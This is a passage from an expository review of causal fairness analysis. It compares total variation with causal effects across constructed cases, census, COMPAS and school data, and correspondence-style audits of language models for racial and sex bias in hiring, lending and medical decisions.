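where W is performance and Y is pay. The two effects of sex cancel, so Y = u_W + u_Y. The average salaries are equal and TV is 0. TE is 0 as well, and in this model it is 0 for every single employee. Only a comparison of women and men who perform equally well reveals the missing unit of pay. That comparison adjusts for a mediator, which is the right thing to do when the question is about the direct effect and no hidden factor influences both performance and pay.

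*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) reaches nearly the same equations from the opposite direction, starting with an analyst who wants a prediction unrelated to the attribute. The data include a measurement that the attribute raises one for one, W = A + ε, so the analyst chooses Ŷ = W − A. The attribute raises the prediction through W and lowers it directly by the same amount, and the two effects cancel. Statisticians call such a distribution *unfaithful*, because the lack of association comes from exact cancellation, which the analyst arranged, and not from a missing arrow in the diagram.

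In the start-up, subtracting A is discrimination because W is good work that deserves pay. If W were a test score inflated by private tutoring that only one group could afford, many people would consider the same subtraction a fair correction. TV and TE are 0 in both cases. To judge such a case, an auditor has to know what W measures and decide whether differences in W should affect the prediction.

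Even when the TE is 0, an individual's result may depend on the attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim give a second model of the salaries with the same causal diagram and data distribution. In it, a man who performs above the average for men would have performed below the average for women if he had been a woman, and vice versa. His pay would change with his sex, although the changes still average out to 0. Silva makes a similar point about the term ε. The prediction W − A treats each person equally only if ε would be the same whichever group the person belonged to. No experiment can show whether this is true, because nobody can observe one person in both groups.

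The last start-up hires accountants by their score on an accountancy test. Women score higher than men of the same age, and older candidates score higher than younger ones. But the women who apply are younger than the men, because women tend to leave the profession earlier. The two effects cancel out, so women's and men's scores have the same distribution and TV is 0. An authority that compared candidates by test score alone would certify the process as fair.

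Plečko and Bareinboim report that an indirect effect of 14 points, through the test, offsets a spurious effect of 14 points, through age. Their equations actually give about 15 points, and only when the average is over the men. If the men had been women of the same age, their hiring rate would have been 87% instead of 72%. For the women who applied, being a woman raises the hiring rate by about 22 points, because as men they would have had a rate of only 50%. TE is the average of the two effects, about 19 points in the women's favour. As in the case of the teachers, TV is 0 although TE is large, but here the effect benefits the group that an auditor would expect to be at a disadvantage.

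An auditor could not obtain these figures from the start-up's records by adjusting for age. In the model as written, every woman is younger than every man, so women and men cannot be compared at the same age and the positivity assumption fails.

Even the exact figure would not settle whether the process is fair, because the data and the causal diagram are the same whatever makes women leave accountancy. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that the cancellation may be acceptable if women leave willingly for other professions. If bad conditions drive them out, the start-up hires women no more often than men of the same age, even though the women are better, and one could reasonably call that unfair.

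### Possible and common

One invented case is enough to refute a general rule, such as the rule that a model with a TV of 0 does not discriminate, but it is no evidence of how often the rule fails, because the author picked the numbers. In the teacher case, a firing rate of 6.75% is the only value that makes TV exactly 0, given the other numbers. At a rate of 5%, TV would be 1.4 points and TE 9.5, and at 10%, TV would be −2.6 and TE 7. The gap between the measures is wide at these rates too, and that gap would mislead an auditor.

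The start-up example with the age reversal is more fragile, because the gaps cancel only if half the applicants are younger. If 70% were younger, TE would be −8 points, and an auditor would notice that something was wrong, but not how large the gaps are at each age. Real hiring data may contain such reversals, but they would balance only by chance.

However, developers can produce such a balance without luck if they select a model for its lack of association with the attribute, as Silva's analyst does. How common this is depends on what developers do in practice, which constructed cases cannot show.

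## Analyses of recorded data: admissions, income and risk scores

In a constructed case, the author decides which variables are confounders, but an analyst with records of real people has to find out or assume which ones are. A wrong assumption can change the total effect by more than the size of the effect under study.

### What an analyst has to assume

TV requires no causal assumptions. To estimate TE from the same records, an analyst must assume that every variable is correctly classified as a confounder or mediator, that no confounder is missing, and that both groups are present at every level of the confounders.

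Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, derive the adjustment formula in a way that makes it clear where these assumptions come in. Take the approval rate if every applicant were assigned to group a, and split it by age:

P(Ŷ_a=1) = Σ_z P(Ŷ_a=1 | z) P(z)

So far this is only arithmetic. The next step is to let the applicants who really belong to group a stand in for everyone of their age:

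P(Ŷ_a=1 | z) = P(Ŷ_a=1 | a, z)

This holds only if, among people of the same age, group membership is unrelated to what the model would predict for them under a given assignment. The equation can fail if the analyst omits a confounder or treats a mediator as one. If group a has no members of some age, the right-hand side is undefined. The last step is safe because members of group a already have the attribute, so their prediction under the assignment is the one they actually got, and the right-hand side is their approval rate in the records.

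The formula requires only one member of each group at each age, but a usable estimate requires more. In lecture slides on their framework, Plečko and Bareinboim therefore require each group's share at every level to exceed a fixed positive number.

The standard fairness model only requires assumptions about how the variables are sorted and that there are no hidden common causes. It does not specify the arrows among the confounders or among the mediators, and Plečko and Bareinboim prove that these arrows make no difference to TE or to its direct and indirect parts.

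In medicine, time order helps separate a drug's possible effects from other variables, because whatever a doctor records before the first dose cannot be an effect of the drug. Time order helps less with sex and race, which are present from birth, so nearly everything in a bank's or an employer's files comes later and could be an effect of them.

### Bounds as a fallback

When an analyst cannot defend the assumptions, the records still rule out some values of TE. Suppose the bank approves 200 of its 400 female applicants and 360 of its 600 male applicants, so that TV is −10 points, and the auditor assumes nothing about confounders. If all 1,000 applicants were women, the 200 women already approved would still be approved, along with between 0 and 600 of the other applicants, so the overall approval rate would be between 20% and 80%. If all the applicants were men, it would be between 36% and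 76%. TE is therefore between −56 and +44 points. For a yes/no prediction, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, however many people apply.

To narrow the range, the auditor has to rule out some causal diagrams. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* describes a procedure for this. A search algorithm discards diagrams that conflict with the associations in the data, and the auditor then discards those that conflict with common knowledge, such as a diagram in which sex influences age. The remaining diagrams may include hidden common causes. For each diagram, a second algorithm draws thousands of complete causal models that fit the records and calculates the direct, indirect and spurious effects in each model. The hidden causes can take any form, but a theorem in the paper shows that a limited number of hidden types of person is enough to reproduce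 the records and the effect (17 types for four yes/no variables that share hidden causes). The auditor reports the range covering the middle 95% of the results. In a test on 50,000 simulated records, the ranges contained the true values of all three effects.

More data will shrink only the part of such a range that comes from sampling error. The rest comes from models that fit the records equally well. How often the algorithm draws each model depends partly on a starting distribution that the analyst chose. To avoid this dependence, an auditor can instead report the lowest and highest values, which approximate the worst case.

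### What the model's code adds

An auditor who can run the model can find the direct effect without a causal diagram. For men, the auditor reruns each record with the sex field changed to female and all other fields the same, then averages the changes in the predictions. If sex is not an input, the direct effect is zero.

An auditor cannot learn from the code what a man's income would have been had he been a woman. That income depends on employers, schools and families, and the auditor can only estimate it from records about people, under the assumptions above. So access to the code is not enough to determine the indirect effect or TE.

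However, an auditor who has all of a model's inputs can see everything about an applicant that directly affects the prediction, whereas a human loan officer may react to an accent or manner that no file records. A hidden factor such as skill with paperwork can affect the model's prediction only through those inputs. Hidden factors that affect both the attribute and the inputs are still a problem.

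Most published analyses study a recorded outcome Y, such as a salary, rather than predictions. Their results carry over to a model in one special case. Plečko and Bareinboim call a predictor an *efficient learner* if its output for each person is the true rate P(Y=1 | a, z, w) among people with the same attribute, confounders and mediators. Averaging these outputs over the mediators gives the recorded rate for each group at each level of the confounders, so TV and TE are the same for the predictions as for the outcomes.

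A cut-off alone can break this equality. Suppose a model outputs "yes" only when a person's estimated chance of a high salary is above one half, and nobody's is. The model will output "no" for everyone, so both measures will be zero for the predictions, however large they are for the salaries.

### Admissions at Berkeley and salaries in government

The simplest analysis has no confounders. It uses recorded admission decisions made by people at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when the six largest departments admitted women at a rate about 14 percentage points below that of men. In Plečko and Bareinboim's diagram, sex influences the choice of department, both may influence admission, and no arrow points into sex. TE therefore equals TV, at about −14 points, and the dispute is about how much of this difference is a direct effect of sex.

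They illustrate this with two kinds of department. The sciences admit 80% of applicants of either sex, and the arts and humanities admit 10%. Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to the sciences, so the overall admission rates are 45% for women and 59% for men. This 14-point gap is entirely an indirect effect through department, and an analyst who adjusted for department would find no gap. The example shows only that the gap is compatible with a direct effect of zero. Other numbers could produce the same gap with half of it direct.

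As Plečko and Bareinboim remark, society may be at fault if it discourages women from some departments, even when the university is not. TE includes that influence on department choice. Someone who wants to know whether admissions staff treated women worse needs the direct effect. Hidden differences between applicants to the same department also matter for that effect.

Their analysis of salaries has real confounders, namely age, race and nationality. The mediators are marital and family status, education and information about the job. The outcome is again recorded, in dollars. In the data, from the 2018 census, women employed by the US government earned $14,000 a year less than men on average. In the February 2023 version of their book, the direct effect accounts for $9,980 of the gap (with a 95% margin of $1,049) and the indirect effect for $5,126 (margin $778). Both effects are averages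 over the women and are to their disadvantage.

The spurious effect in the same analysis is −$1,675 (margin $955), but the printed signs are inconsistent. The book's formula subtracts the spurious effect, which gives a total gap of $16,781. Adding it instead gives $13,431, which is close enough to $14,000 given the margins and rounding. The lecture slides by Plečko and Bareinboim show the formula once with a plus and once with a minus.

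The direct and indirect effects add up to $15,106, which is more than the gap, so the spurious part must reduce the gap. The women in these data have ages, races and nationalities that go with slightly higher pay, and being a woman lowers their pay by more than the difference in averages. In the report's notation, E1 is about −$15,100 while TV is −$14,000.

The "direct" effect on recorded salary covers everything that does not pass through a recorded mediator. If the data lack some influence on pay, such as time out of work to raise children, the $9,980 includes its contribution. Plečko and Bareinboim treat this figure as evidence of disparate treatment, which is reasonable only to the extent that the list of mediators is complete.

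### Sex and income in the Adult data

The Adult data, an extract of US census records from the 1990s, is a standard test case in fairness research. The outcome is whether a person's recorded income is above $50,000. Berarducci and colleagues analyse a revised version with FAIRMIND, a program they wrote for people without training in causal inference. The user supplies the data, names the attribute and the outcome, and sorts the other variables into confounders and mediators. The program fits a network of probability tables to the records, calculates TV, TE and their parts, and passes the numbers to a large language model, which writes a report in plain language.

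They compare women and men twice, using a different set of variables each time. Each figure is the difference in percentage points between the shares of women and men with low incomes (women minus men), so a positive figure means women are worse off.

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Working hours | Working hours, occupation |
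| TV | about 19 | 17.4 |
| TE | between 16 and 19 | 0.5 |
| Direct effect | about 16 | −0.5 |
| Spurious effect | 3 at most | 16.8 |

Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the first analysis that the gap is mainly causal. They conclude from the second that there is "no substantial discrimination" and that the gap is mostly an artefact of confounding. The native country variable contributes almost nothing to this reversal (−0.02 points), while the relationship variable contributes 16.85 points. The second conclusion therefore depends on whether relationship is a confounder.

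The relationship variable records a person's place in the household, with categories that include "husband" and "wife". An attribute cannot affect its own confounders, but sex plainly affects relationship. If do(a1) assigns a married man to be a woman, he becomes a wife, yet treating relationship as a confounder would require the analyst to keep him in the "husband" category. Plečko and Bareinboim put marital and family status among the mediators in their census analysis. Berarducci and colleagues themselves treat relationship as a mediator when they analyze race in the Adult data.

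Even if relationship were a confounder, perhaps because married people differ from single people in ways that their sex did not cause, adjusting for it would still fail. The adjustment requires the share of low incomes among women who are husbands, and apart from recording errors there are no such women, so positivity fails at one of the most common levels of the variable.

FAIRMIND returns a figure anyway because it uses *Laplace smoothing*, which adds one to every count so that none is zero. For a group with nobody in the records, low and high incomes each get a count of one, which gives a low-income rate of 50%. If 55% of the husbands in the records have low incomes, the calculation will show women as 5 points better off than men among husbands. That difference is not based on any woman's income. The same happens for wives, with the sexes reversed. Husbands make up a large part of the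 data, so these invented rates strongly affect a TE of 0.5 points.

That leaves a comparison of women and men in the other categories, such as unmarried people and those who live with their parents. The variable puts husbands and wives in different categories, so married women are never compared with married men, which is the comparison a reader would expect. Merging the two categories would solve that problem, but the analyst would still have to argue that being a woman does not influence whether and when a person marries.

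If relationship is reclassified as a mediator, native country is the only remaining confounder. TE should then be close to the TV of 17.4 points, unless native country has much more influence alone than alongside relationship. Reclassifying this one variable would therefore change TE by about 17 points, regardless of the number of records.

The two values of TV also differ, although they should be identical. They describe the same people, attribute and outcome, and TV does not depend on confounders or mediators. Smoothing is probably the reason. The second analysis divides people by sex, relationship, country, hours and occupation, which makes tens of thousands of combinations. Many contain few people or none, and the added counts pull their rates towards 50%, which narrows the gap between women and men. Users of such a program can check for this problem by calculating TV directly from the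 attribute and outcome columns. If the program's TV is noticeably different, the data are too sparse for the chosen variables, and its TE is even less reliable.

The first analysis is more believable, but it also has weaknesses. It treats education as a confounder, whereas Plečko and Bareinboim give educational level as an example of a mediator, since a person's sex may influence how long they stay at school. If education were not counted as a confounder, none would remain, and TE would equal TV at about 19 points. This matters little here because TE is large in either case.

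The omission of age is more serious. Plečko and Bareinboim tested the Adult data and found that sex is associated with age and race, with p-values below 0.001. Age very probably influences income, yet neither analysis of sex uses it, although the dataset includes it. Some of the 16 points may therefore be spurious.

A third analysis examines race, an attribute with more than two values. Berarducci and colleagues compare African-American and Indigenous people with three other groups, using age and native country as confounders. The six pairwise total effects range from −12.6 to +9.5 points, but their simple average is 0.6. Positive and negative effects largely cancel in the average, so an auditor who reported only that figure would miss the pairwise effects.

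The paper reports an average of 0.7 points when the pairs are weighted by group size. This figure is hard to understand, because White people are by far the largest comparison group and both effects that involve them are negative (−4.0 and −12.6), so the weighted average should be negative.

The instructions restrict the language model to the numbers it receives. This guards against invented figures, but a TE of 0.5 can enter the report as easily as one of 16. Berarducci and colleagues suggest that a later version could use algorithms to tell confounders from mediators. Since the data are consistent with treating the relationship variable as either one, such an algorithm would need outside information, such as the fact that husbands are men.

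### ADHD and school grades

*Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (Ai, 2026) checks the assumptions more thoroughly. The data come from a US survey that followed about 23,000 students from the ninth grade onwards. The attribute is a diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The main outcome is the average grade in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) for 14,600 students, 1,570 of whom have a diagnosis. The confounders are race, sex, family background, and the students' educational expectations and identification with science in the ninth grade. The mediators are eleventh-grade mathematics courses and science clubs.

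Students with a diagnosis had grades 0.670 standard deviations below the others. Ai divides this TV into a direct effect of −0.424, an indirect effect of −0.102 and a spurious effect of −0.144. The direct and indirect effects add up to −0.526. A separate method, a causal forest, estimates effects for many small subgroups and averages them, giving a TE of −0.530 (95% interval −0.59 to −0.47). The −0.526 is an average over students without a diagnosis (E0), not all students, but they make up nine-tenths of the sample, so E0 and TE should be close.

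The gap is much smaller for a second outcome, how strongly students identify with science in the eleventh grade. TV is about −0.07, but more than half of that is spurious, and the estimated TE of −0.026 is not distinguishable from zero. Reporting TV alone would have suggested that a diagnosis weakens students' identification with science, but the study provides no good evidence that it does.

Ai then estimates that a missing confounder would have to account for about 14% of the remaining variation in both diagnosis and grades to explain away the effect on grades. Among the recorded confounders, sex is the most closely tied to diagnosis and accounts for 1.7% of the variation in it, while family background is the best predictor of grades and accounts for 7.8% of the variation in them. To check positivity, Ai removed the students with the most extreme estimated probabilities of a diagnosis,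 up to the fifth percentile, and every effect changed by less than 0.05.

Neither check can detect a mediator among the confounders. Many children are diagnosed with ADHD well before the ninth grade, so by then it may already have lowered their expectations. Of the diagnosed students, 17.6% expected to end their education with a high school diploma, compared with 9.8% of the others. If ADHD caused some of that difference, part of the −0.144 belongs to TE. The survey's time order guarantees that the confounders precede the mediators, but not that they precede the diagnosis.

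A large TE does not amount to discrimination in this case either. ADHD makes it harder to concentrate, which can lower grades even in a school that treats everyone fairly. Ai mentions stigma and school practices as possible explanations of the direct effect, but the data cannot separate their effects from those of the condition itself.

### COMPAS risk scores

COMPAS is commercial software that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Its scores are predictions, unlike salaries or grades. Its makers do not disclose how it works, so auditors have only the scores and some facts about the defendants.

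Plečko and Bareinboim report that the software classified non-White people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than White people. They treat age and sex as confounders, and the numbers of juvenile and earlier offences and the severity of the charge as mediators. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) uses the same diagram to estimate one part of the difference. The rate for White people is 2.6 points (±0.4) lower than it would be if everyone were White. The paper adds the confounders one at a time and attributes 0.4 points of this gap to sex and 2.2 to age.

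The 2.6 points are the difference between White people and everyone, White people included. Dividing by the non-White share gives the baseline difference. If two-thirds of the people in the records are non-White, the baseline difference is 3.9 points, which leaves an effect of race on the non-White group (E1) of about 5 of the 9 points. Some of that effect may come through earlier offences, and the diagram does not show whether those reflect behaviour or policing.

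*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* uses COMPAS data from the same source but reports a TV of 25.4 points, compared with 9 in the first example. It compares African-American defendants with all others, and the outcome is a score above 5 on a scale of 1 to 10. The change of groups and cut-off may explain part of the difference. It is also possible that the 9 points refer to recorded reoffending, since the first example is somewhat unclear about what Y means.

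The larger disagreement is over the diagram, which was produced by a search algorithm together with the analysts' background knowledge. In it, race has no influence on the score, either directly or through criminal records, so the direct effect, the indirect effect and TE are all zero by assumption. Without any causal path, the spurious effect equals TV by definition, and its narrow range of 23.5 to 27.7 points reflects only sampling error. The paper also describes the result as the increase in risk if a defendant of another race had been African-American, but under its own diagram that change would not affect the defendant's score.

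The assumption that race does not influence the score through criminal records is a strong one. The same paper, when introducing its method, gives the example of judges who are harsher towards one race, so that race influences a defendant's record. If the diagram includes an arrow from race to criminal record, TE need not be zero, so the choice of diagram decides whether the analysis can find any effect of race on the score. People who believe that policing or sentencing is biased have good reason to reject the diagram without that arrow.

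The diagram leaves more undetermined for age and sex. Defendants over 30 are 20.2 points less likely to get a high score than younger ones. The spurious effect could be anywhere from −26.1 to +31.6 points, so even its sign is unknown, but among the older defendants, being under 30 would directly raise the chance of a high score by between 3.3 and 45.1 points. For sex, TV is 6.3 points, with men scoring higher, and the ranges for the indirect and spurious effects both include zero.

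The paper argues that the 25 points should count as unfair even with a TE of zero for race, because a spurious path might run through something like a defendant's zip code, and a risk score should not depend on such a path. It adds that the same path might be no one's fault if the outcome were actual reoffending. On that view, TV is the appropriate measure for a prediction even where TE is zero.

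Plečko and Bareinboim also used the COMPAS data to test what happens when developers aim for a TV of zero. They compared an ordinary random forest with three well-known methods for fair prediction. One reweights the training data, one adds a constraint during training, and one alters the model's outputs afterwards. All three reduced TV substantially, but none removed the direct, indirect and spurious effects. Their theorem about offsetting effects covers only linear models, but this experiment suggests that the problem extends to methods in practical use.

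## Experiments that assign the attribute at random

An experiment can avoid the assumptions about confounders that analyses of recorded data require. Researchers cannot randomise an applicant's race or sex, but they can randomly assign which race or sex an application suggests to an employer or a model.

### Identical applications with random names

In a *correspondence study*, researchers write fictitious applications, give each one a randomly chosen name that suggests a race or sex, send them to real employers and count the replies. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) applied this method to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names.

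Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger study. They chose 108 of the largest US companies and applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, every one in a different county. For most jobs, they sent four pairs of applications, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. A name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of people with it belong to one race. The researchers also randomised each applicant's sex, age, schooling and work history. They sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 23.0% of the applicants with Black names and 25.1% of those with white names.

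Because chance alone decided the names, the two groups of applicants had the same qualifications on average and applied for the same jobs. In the earlier formula for TV − TE, the difference P(z | a1) − P(z | a0) is then zero for every confounder, including those that nobody recorded. Let S be the signal, with s1 for a Black name and s0 for a white one. Within the experiment,

P(Ŷ=1 | s1) − P(Ŷ=1 | s0) = P(Ŷ=1 | do(s1)) − P(Ŷ=1 | do(s0))

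so the raw gap is also the total effect of the name. In a finite sample, chance can still leave small imbalances. Here 48.5% of the applicants with Black names had an associate degree, compared with 47.6% of the others. Adjusting for degrees, region and timing barely changes the gap, which comes to −2.1 points.

Companies varied widely around that average. The 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the standard deviation of the gap across companies was 2.7 percentage points.

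### The effect of a signal and the effect of an attribute

*What's in a Name?*, an audit of language models from 2024, notes that such studies identify the effect of names and do not directly identify the effect of race. To see the difference, let x be everything in an application apart from the signal, and let r(s, x) be the rate at which an employer or model accepts applications with signal s and content x. If Q(x) is the share of the researchers' applications with content x, the experiment measures

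Σ_x [r(s1, x) − r(s0, x)] Q(x)

Now suppose that the decision depends only on the application, and that all members of each group send that group's signal. The total effect of the attribute is then

TE = Σ_x [r(s1, x) − r(s0, x)] P(x | do(a1)) + Σ_x r(s0, x) [P(x | do(a1)) − P(x | do(a0))]

The first sum is the effect of the signal, averaged over the applications that people would send if everyone belonged to a1. The second sum is the effect of the attribute on the content of the applications. (Replacing each do(a) with plain a turns the formula into TV, and the second sum then includes confounding as well.)

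A correspondence study leaves out the second sum entirely. The experiment begins when someone reads the application, so it misses any earlier effect of race or sex on a person's schooling or work history. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in an early version of *Systemic Discrimination*, illustrate this with the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. Fewer Black employees had one, partly because of discrimination in schools, and the diploma had no bearing on how well people did the work. The company treated Black and white employees with the same education alike, so an experiment that varied only the name would have shown no difference in treatment. The Court still found the rule discriminatory.

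The measured effect also depends on the weights Q(x) in the first sum, which the researchers choose. In the later version of their paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) sent applications to car-industry firms, which had shown the largest racial gaps in the study by Kline and colleagues. Among applicants with no work experience, the callback rate was 13 percentage points higher for those with white names. Among applicants with one previous job, the difference was 4 points. A study that used only applicants with one previous job would therefore report less than a third of the effect that a study of beginners would find at the same firms.

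Bohren and colleagues use these results to estimate part of what a single experiment omits. Their *iterated audit* follows applicants through two rounds of hiring. Firms that turn down Black beginners in the first round leave them with less experience for the second. Experience raised the callback rate by 10 percentage points overall. The researchers combined the callback rates with data on local vacancies and a survey of hiring managers, who reported how often callbacks lead to jobs. About half of the racial discrimination in the second round came from the names on otherwise equal applications, and the other half came from the experience that Black applicants had missed.

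In a second experiment, they used a language model to write recommendation letters for identical résumés with male or female names. Hiring managers assigned 21% higher wages to men with letters written for men than to women with letters written for women. When the women had the men's letters, the difference was no longer significant. An experiment that changed only the name on the application would have missed nearly all of this gap. Even the iterated audit does not measure all of TE, because it includes only the earlier decisions that the researchers chose to study. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) adds that audits usually measure a single episode, such as one job search, and cannot easily cover jobs that people find through friends.

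### Swapping names and labels in the inputs to language models

Researchers studying employers usually have to compare different applications, but an auditor of a model can rerun the same application with only the signal changed, as in the earlier calculation of a direct effect.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the design of Kline and colleagues with 14 language models in place of employers. They took about 6,000 real job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, identical except for their names. Each model decided whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, invited white-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named ones, almost exactly the gap among employers. (Gao and colleagues describe the model's gap as larger, but they give the employers' gap as 1.6 points instead of the published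 2.1.) None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

These averages hide many individual differences. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a net gap of 3 points. Some of the differences may be reactions to particular names rather than to race.

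Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black-named candidates less often than white-named ones by 0.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Names thus appear to have a small effect on hiring decisions in recent models, and the direction of that effect has varied by model.

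The effects are much larger in an audit of mortgage decisions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They then resubmitted each application with the minority share and relative income of a mostly white neighbourhood that had a similar income and was in the same metropolitan area, leaving the applicant's own finances unchanged. For applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions. Two other models also refused the originals significantly more often in most comparisons, while Mistral-7B showed almost no difference. But when Mistral refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for refusing the original, an effect that an auditor who looked only at decisions would have missed.

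All of these applications came from minority neighbourhoods, so the average resembles the group-specific effect E1 more than TE. Lenders had also refused every one of them in reality, so the 20.6-point difference is an average over people whose applications were already weak in some respect. The difference among ordinary applicants could be larger or smaller. The signal also describes the neighbourhood rather than the applicant, and not everyone in a Hispanic neighbourhood is Hispanic.

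Agarwal and colleagues also quote raw figures for human lenders, who refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for a common type of home loan in 2023. That TV of 10.8 points is not comparable with the models' results because it covers different decision-makers and all applicants, and includes differences in income and credit that the experiment held fixed.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave written cases of patients in pain to 17 models in 24 configurations. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The text either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name. Language models may give different answers to the same prompt, so Young and Matthews used the same random seed for the versions they compared and measured how often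 answers changed when the patient stayed the same. None of the 1,386 comparisons with the white male patient showed a significant difference after correction, and average pain ratings differed by at most one point on a ten-point scale.

The results for opioids are less reassuring. In a smaller first study with four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 points in how often the models recommended opioids. In one emergency-department study that they cite, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid. The first study could have missed an 11-point gap like this one in a model's recommendations. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity, since models recommended the high opioid dose for the same white male patient in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

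A null result for pain does not extend to other medical decisions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an audit by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended mental health assessments roughly six times as often for some patients labelled LGBTQIA+ as for other groups, although the clinical facts were the same.

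### Raw gaps and signal effects in the same applications

To properly compare TV with the effect of a signal, an auditor must measure both for the same model and the same applicants. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had the data to do this in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They obtained the applications of 801 people who had sought teaching jobs in a Texas school district, and used GPT-3.5 to rate each applicant from 1 to 5. When only a rating of 5 counted as success, Black and Hispanic applicants succeeded more often than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants succeeded more often, and with a cut-off of 3 the groups were nearly equal. The estimates of all these raw gaps were imprecise.

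They then made eight versions of each application by changing the names, pronouns and other clues to race and sex. GPT-3.5 gave moderately higher ratings to the versions with female or minority names, as did most of the other seven models they tested. The raw gap at the cut-off of 4 thus disfavoured minority applicants, even though signalling minority status raised the average rating. Both results can be correct, because the real applicants also differed in experience and in their answers to interview questions. However, the sample is too small to establish a reversal, and a gap at a cut-off can differ from a gap in averages.

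Removing names and pronouns from the real applications had little effect on the raw gaps. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a model that deletes names before rating anyone would pass every name-swapping audit. Its ratings could still depend on race through the rest of the application.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to estimate TE itself. They drew 60,884 profiles from US population statistics, so that education and experience varied with sex and race as they do among working people, and wrote a résumé for each profile. Language models scored the résumés from 0 to 100, and the researchers adjusted for confounders such as age. For accountants scored by Llama-3.1-8B, TE was −2.3 points for women relative to men. Yu and colleagues divided this effect into −2.0 through education and experience, +3.0 through names and addresses, and −3.4 as a direct effect.

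The last two figures are doubtful. The résumés do not state anyone's sex, so no direct effect should remain once all their contents are fixed. But the analysis sorts first names into broad types, and few men have names typical of women, so the effect of a name can hardly be separated from that of sex. The two figures add up to −0.3 points, which is a more plausible estimate of the effect of everything apart from qualifications. If so, an auditor who swapped only the names on these résumés would find little difference, even though TE is −2.3 points.

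### What else a name conveys

A common objection to correspondence studies is that names signal social class as well as race. Parents' income and education vary by name, so an employer who ignores an applicant with a distinctively Black name may be reacting to a guess about the applicant's class background. Vohra and Ravikiran concede that their design cannot separate the effect of race from that of class.

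Kline and colleagues tested this objection. If employers responded to class, they should contact people with some Black names more often than people with others, because family background also varies among Black names. The researchers found no detectable differences in contact rates between first names of the same race and sex (p = 0.24). Bertrand and Mullainathan likewise found little evidence that employers infer class from names. These results count against the objection but do not settle it. Employers may not know which Black names are more common in richer families, and may associate all of them with poverty. Class could then explain the whole gap between Black and white names without causing any differences among Black names.

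Another reply is that the employer's reason matters less than the result. An employer who guesses at class from a distinctively Black name still turns away mostly Black applicants. Kline and colleagues make a similar point about employers who judge applicants by stereotypes of their group's productivity. They expect courts to treat such stereotyping as a pretext for illegal discrimination. This is a good answer to whether the employer discriminates, but the effect of a distinctive name is still not equal to the effect of race, since many Black people have names that are also common among white people.

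Researchers can also signal the attribute in several ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, explicit statements, dialect and past conversations as signals to language models. In 32.4% of the comparisons for race and 22.6% of those for sex, a single signal gave a different direction of bias from the majority of signals. Results from names rarely differed from the majority, while results from dialect often did. This gives some support for using names, but an auditor who reports results from only one signal should not present its effect as the effect of race.

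Stating the attribute directly avoids the problem of class but makes the test easier to recognise. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names side by side, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked what the request was for, they usually identified it as a fairness or bias test. The models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications. Either way, such a comparison cannot show how a model treats applicants who differ in other respects.

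Class is less of a problem for sex, because brothers and sisters grow up in the same families, but signals of sex can also carry other information. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions with the same work history, education and skills. The models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. The male and female versions differed in names, titles and pronouns, and also in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a separate test on 300 résumés, the names, titles and pronouns explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable, and the wording explained the rest. The effect of the wording is part of the TE of sex only to the extent that real applicants' sex leads them to describe themselves in these ways. The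 experiment cannot measure how often that happens, because the researchers assigned the wording.

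## When the people in the data are not the population of interest

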